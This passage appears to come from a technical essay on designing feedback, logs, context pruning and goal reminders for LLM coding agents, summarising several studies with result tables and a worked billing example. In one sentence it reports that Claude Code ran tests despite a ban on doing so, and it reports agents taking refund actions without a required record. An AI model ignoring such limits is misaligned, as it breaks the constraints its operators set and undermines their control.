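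In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed. The raw message was "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state", where command 1 is the second command because numbering starts from zero. Another version of the message gave the location and the rejected command in labelled fields. Two more versions, one in prose and one in labelled fields, also listed up to 12 commands that the game would have accepted at that point. With the list, the model took the spork from the open chest and won. The table shows the share of 50 games that each model won.

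| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw message | 28% | 16% |
| Location and observed value | 36% | 18% |
| Location, observed value and valid commands, in prose | 70% | 58% |
| The same three, in labelled fields | 72% | 58% |

The full labelled version beat the raw message by 44 and 42 percentage points, and most of the gain came from the list of valid commands. Prose did about as well as labelled fields, although 50 games are too few to rule out a difference of around 12 points. The labelled version needed slightly fewer attempts.

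The second version added almost no information, because the raw message already gave the number of the failed command and every retry included the rejected plan. These results therefore do not show that the location and the observed value are useless.

The "expected value" here also gives the agent more help than the one in a test report. It is a list of moves the game would accept, and in the chest game one of them was the winning move. A failed assertion shows the right output, but not an edit that would produce it. Even in TextWorld, the list mainly prevented invalid commands. With the prose version, Qwen still lost 15 games, and in 13 of them its last plan was valid but did not reach the goal.

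Extra attempts did not make up for missing information. On a subset of 15 games, Qwen won four games with the raw message, whether it had four attempts or eight. With the full labelled feedback, it won 11 games with four attempts and 12 with eight.

*Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. Five models wrote short Python programs that had to work and resist a particular kind of attack. When a visible test failed, the model could revise its program up to twice, and the final version was then evaluated on hidden tests. Raw feedback contained the logs of all the failed tests. Structured feedback listed at most two failures, with security failures first, and gave each one a label, a description of the property under test and the end of the test's output.

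Structured and raw feedback were tested on the same first drafts. Each did better than the other in six of the 465 cases, and the remaining 453 were ties. Of those ties, 213 were automatic because the first draft passed the visible tests and the harness sent no feedback. The other 240 ties were among the 252 cases where it did send feedback. Structured feedback repaired 80 programs and broke none, while raw feedback repaired 83 and broke three. These counts imply that both kinds of feedback repaired the same 77 programs.

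The two studies agree if we compare only messages with the same information. Both of Liang and colleagues' formats included output from the failing tests, so the model could see what had gone wrong with either one. Ray and Goyal's raw message left out the list that made the difference, but their two complete versions, one in prose and one in labelled fields, had nearly equal results. The missing information most likely explains why the studies seem to disagree, but their tasks and models also differed.

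Tidying a message can also remove useful information. In one case in the security study, raw feedback led to a correct program after one revision. The security-first selection led to a program that was secure but failed a hidden test of deleting nested files.

The facts that a feedback message adds matter more for the model than labelled fields, though labels make the message easier for software to process. If the message adds a list of suspect methods, giving the list to the model in small batches reduces the effect of its order.

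### Logs written for a model

Sometimes execution feedback lacks the fact an agent needs because the program didn't log it. In *ReLog*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model add log statements to a failing Java program, then ran the program. A separate call to the model judged whether the log showed the path the program had taken, the values that mattered and how those values led to the failure. If it didn't, the model revised the log statements, for up to five rounds.

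In a separate debugging role, the same model then read the faulty method and the log, explained the fault and tried to repair it. The table gives results for 311 bugs.

| Log statements | Average per method | Faults identified | Bugs repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 124 | 72 |
| Chosen by GoStatic, a tool that never runs the program | 7.6 | 129 | 78 |
| New method without revision | 4.5 | 118 | 81 |
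| New method, limited to one statement | 1.0 | 142 | 84 |
| New method in full | 5.5 | 159 | 97 |

One statement chosen after looking at real output was more useful than seven or eight chosen without looking at it. GoStatic did worse partly because 18 programs no longer compiled. Two authors graded the explanations and repairs by hand against the known fixes, so the grades could be somewhat biased.

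In one bug, a method returned nothing because a check on a class name had failed. The first log recorded only that the check failed. The revised log printed both values that the check compared, and the model then found the missing case. The billing program could likewise log the currency along with the amount.

It could also log the currency at each stage, not just where the invoice is printed. Zhao and colleagues found that agents' own decisive errors typically came well before the first visible sign of failure, so a log that starts where the failure appears may miss the cause.

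### Facts that are missing

An agent may act without a fact it needs. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, studied this with tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge, where the agent must first look up the charge and check that a refund is allowed. In 43 tasks, they made one decisive record unavailable, so the agent should have stopped. The table shows the number of these tasks in which each model acted anyway.

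| What the agent received | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| The relevant tool results, gathered together | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| A claim by the requester that the missing record was satisfactory | 6 | 10 | 6 |

Gathering the results may have helped all three models, but only Qwen's improvement was clearly larger than chance. A system warning that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect on any of them. Adding irrelevant records to the gathered results led to about one extra lookup per task.

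The requester's claim had the largest effect, and it made agents more cautious. The researchers interpret this as a reaction to the conflict between the claim and the evidence. Agents may instead have become more cautious because the claim named the missing record, which the general warning did not. A harness could therefore name the specific fact that nobody has checked, although the study did not test this.

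Agents also responded more strongly to evidence against an action than to missing evidence. Compared with the original record, they acted 55 to 70 percentage points less often when the record showed that the action was not allowed, and 37 to 45 points less often when the record was unavailable. The first comparison covers only about half as many tasks, but the difference is still a reason to write "no currency in billing.toml" instead of printing the settings and leaving the agent to notice that the currency is missing.

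### When running the code helps

An agent does not always need execution feedback to repair a bug. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 200 bugs from open-source projects, with and without a ban on running tests and project scripts. On average, the two commercial agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, repaired 68.5% of the bugs under the ban and 69.75% without it. The ban also cut Claude Code's token use by more than half.

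Claude Code sometimes ran tests despite the ban. When the researchers blocked the test commands on half of the bugs, it repaired 63%, compared with 67% when it could run anything. None of the differences was statistically significant, but each of the six comparisons had only 100 bugs, and only one was precise enough to rule out a five-point gap.

This is partly because the agents could usually find the right file by reading the issue report and the code. On the bugs that Claude Code repaired both with and without the ban, just under half of its test runs before the first edit gave a usable clue about where the fault was.

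The agents' own tests were also poor at detecting wrong repairs. For bugs that an agent failed to repair under either condition, at least one of its tests passed in 81% of the runs where Claude Code tested its edits, and in all such runs for Codex. Better wording of the feedback cannot fix this problem, because a weak test that passes produces no failure to describe. The same problem appeared in the security study. When the prompt included the visible tests, all 55 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's first drafts passed them, but about 18% failed the hidden ones.

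The third agent, OpenCode with the older Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, did best when its prompt set a budget of one test run. It repaired 14% and 17% of the bugs in the two halves of the test set, compared with 6% and 14% when it had no limit. The paper attributes this to unlimited test output crowding the model's small context. The paper's counts of test runs do not support that explanation, because the agent mostly ignored the budget and completed 10 to 12 test runs per bug, about as many as without a limit.

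Every bug in this study came with an issue report. The billing agent has been told only that something is wrong with the invoices, so running the job is probably more useful in its case.

### How much old output to keep

In a preliminary test for *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found that tool output made up about 84% of the tokens in a coding agent's average turn. They then compared two ways of shortening the transcript on 500 real bugs. One replaced all tool output older than the last ten turns with a short placeholder, but kept the agent's reasoning and actions. The other had a model summarise 21 old turns at a time and left the last ten turns unchanged. The table shows the share of bugs solved and the average cost per bug.

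| Model | Full history | Old output hidden | Old turns summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

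Hiding old output cut costs by about half for four of the five set-ups, and agents solved about as many bugs as they did with summaries, or more. The results were generally good except for Gemini with reasoning, which lost four points when the harness hid old output and nine when it used summaries. Both losses were statistically significant.

Summaries are expensive partly because the model has to write them and partly because they can make runs longer. Gemini without reasoning averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 when output was hidden instead. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries make signs of failure less obvious, so the agent continues when it would otherwise stop.

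The right number of turns to keep depends on the harness. Keeping ten worked well in SWE-agent, but performance dropped sharply with the same setting in OpenHands, where keeping 58 gave good results. This may be because OpenHands leaves failed attempts with syntax errors in the transcript, so ten turns contain less useful material.

In a small test on 50 bugs, combining hiding with summaries worked best. The harness hid old output from the start and summarized only after many more turns had accumulated. This cost 7% less than hiding alone and 11% less than summaries alone, but the combination cost more when both methods kept their original settings.

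A fixed window can also cause the recency bias that a developer is trying to fix, because it hides results by age, regardless of whether they are still true or relevant. After ten more turns, the billing log's line about the default currency would disappear, and the agent would see only recent output. A safer version would keep unresolved findings, such as the missing currency, in a short list outside the hidden output, but this study did not test one.

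### Where to put the goal

A harness can also repeat the goal and constraints at the end of the transcript. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent, OpenDev, that does this with short reminders just before the next model call. For example, if the agent declares a job finished while its to-do list has an open item, the harness adds a user message naming that item. The rationale is that early instructions lose influence as a session grows.

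Little controlled evidence supports putting the goal last. The most direct test, *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (2026), put the same instruction in the system prompt, before the query, after the query, and in every combination of the three. An instruction placed only after the query did no better than one placed only earlier. The difference was 0.3 points on a text-similarity score and 0.6 points in accuracy, and both could be due to chance. A second copy raised the similarity score by just 1.4 points.

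Other comparisons don't give a general rule for where to put instructions either. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) moved a block of 160 rules from the system prompt to the start of the user's message. Compliance rose by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and fell by 8.7 for Gemini Flash, with no clear change for Claude Sonnet 5. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), models followed instructions 26% of the time when the instructions were in a tool's description and 65% when the prompt repeated them. But what an instruction asked for explained four times as much of the variation in compliance as where it appeared. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent link between an instruction's position in a list and how often models followed that instruction.

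In long runs, an agent's goal may be much further back than in these prompts, so reminders could matter more. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that reminding models of the goal at the fourth and seventh turns reduced drift in conversations. In *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a second model followed an agent's recent steps and decided when to insert a reminder. This raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 37.6% to 45.9%, and worked better than always inserting a reminder.

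The second model was Claude Opus 4.6, which is stronger than the agent it was helping, and its reminders could include facts and failed attempts as well as the goal. When Opus 4.6 was both the agent and the model writing the reminders, the gain was only 2.4 points. The researchers didn't also insert the same reminders earlier in the transcript, so their results don't isolate the effect of position.

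In two experiments from earlier sections, the checklist of finished steps and the instruction to read the documentation both worked better in the latest user message than in the system prompt, though the type of message may have mattered more than its position.

Restating the goal does not fully undo the effect of what is already in the transcript. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations in which users revised their requests. The model did better when it was given the correct final request, but still worse than when it got that request in a single turn.

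A short reminder of the goal is worth trying because it takes few tokens, and adding it at the end preserves the provider's cache of the earlier transcript. If the goal has changed, the reminder should include only the current version.

### The billing feedback, rewritten

In the original incident, the important log line came several results before the failed test. Shortened further, the feedback was this:

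```
09:14:02 INFO config: no currency in billing.toml, using default USD
(four other log lines, directory listing, price file, package check)

>       assert format_total(draft) == "€1,250.00"
E       assert '$1,250.00' == '€1,250.00'
FAILED test_invoice_formatter.py::test_total
```

A better version would put the relevant facts in one message:

```
Billing feedback for code version 4c1e (current)

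Log, oldest first:
  config: no currency in billing.toml, using default USD
  billing: 212 draft invoices written, currency USD
  format_total: received 1250.00 USD, returned "$1,250.00"
  (3 other lines are in billing.log)

Test run: 1 test, 1 failed (test_invoice_formatter.py::test_total)
  expected "€1,250.00"
  returned "$1,250.00"

Not checked: what format_total returns for a draft in EUR

Task: repair the billing program so that new invoices are correct.
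Customers pay in euros.
```

The evidence for these changes varies in strength:

| Change | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Log the currency at each stage | Shows that the formatter received dollars | Fairly good: added facts helped in TextWorld and in the Java repairs |
| Put the fallback beside the failure | The agent need not connect results from distant steps | Weak: gathering results clearly helped one model of three |
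| Name what nobody has checked | Points to a specific gap | Untested: a general warning had no clear effect |
| Leave out routine log lines | Removes irrelevant text | Indirect: irrelevant records led to extra lookups |
| Give the code version | The harness can reject the report after an edit | Outdated reports led models to break working code |
| Restate the task at the end | Keeps the goal near the next action | Thin |

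Logging the currency also makes the message easier to assemble. The formatter's new log line and the configuration loader's both contain "USD", so a harness can link them with a text search.

The new message leaves out the cause of the failure because a wrong guess, such as "the configuration loader is at fault", would mislead the agent. The message also doesn't stop an agent from repeating a failed edit, which may require replacing or blocking that edit.

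To check whether the rewrite helps, a developer can save the transcript and files just before the agent's first edit and start fifty runs from each of four versions:

1. the original feedback
2. the original feedback with the formatter's new log line added
3. the full rewrite
4. the full rewrite with the log and the test result in the opposite order

Comparing the first two shows the effect of the new fact. The third shows whether the other changes add anything, and the fourth shows whether the order of the log and the test result matters. In each run, the developer should record which component the agent edits first and whether new drafts end up in euros, since a passing test does not prove that they do.

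With fifty runs per version, a fall in formatter edits from 80% to 50% would be clear, but a fall from 80% to 70% could easily be chance. The developer should also save the exact input the model received. *EnactOpt* (Feng, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a method for improving the harnesses of robots and simulated household agents, distinguishes feedback that never reached the model from feedback the model received but used badly. If the currency line was missing from the input, the harness needs fixing. If the line was there and the agent still edited the formatter, another change to the log is less likely to help.

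The same check needs a second incident, in which the configuration is correct and the formatter prints the wrong currency sign. There, the new log line would show that the formatter received euros and returned a dollar amount, and the agent should edit the formatter. Without this control, a message that just steered agents away from the formatter would look like an improvement. Testing on a dozen of the developer's own past failures would be better still, because even fifty runs of one incident are evidence about only that incident.
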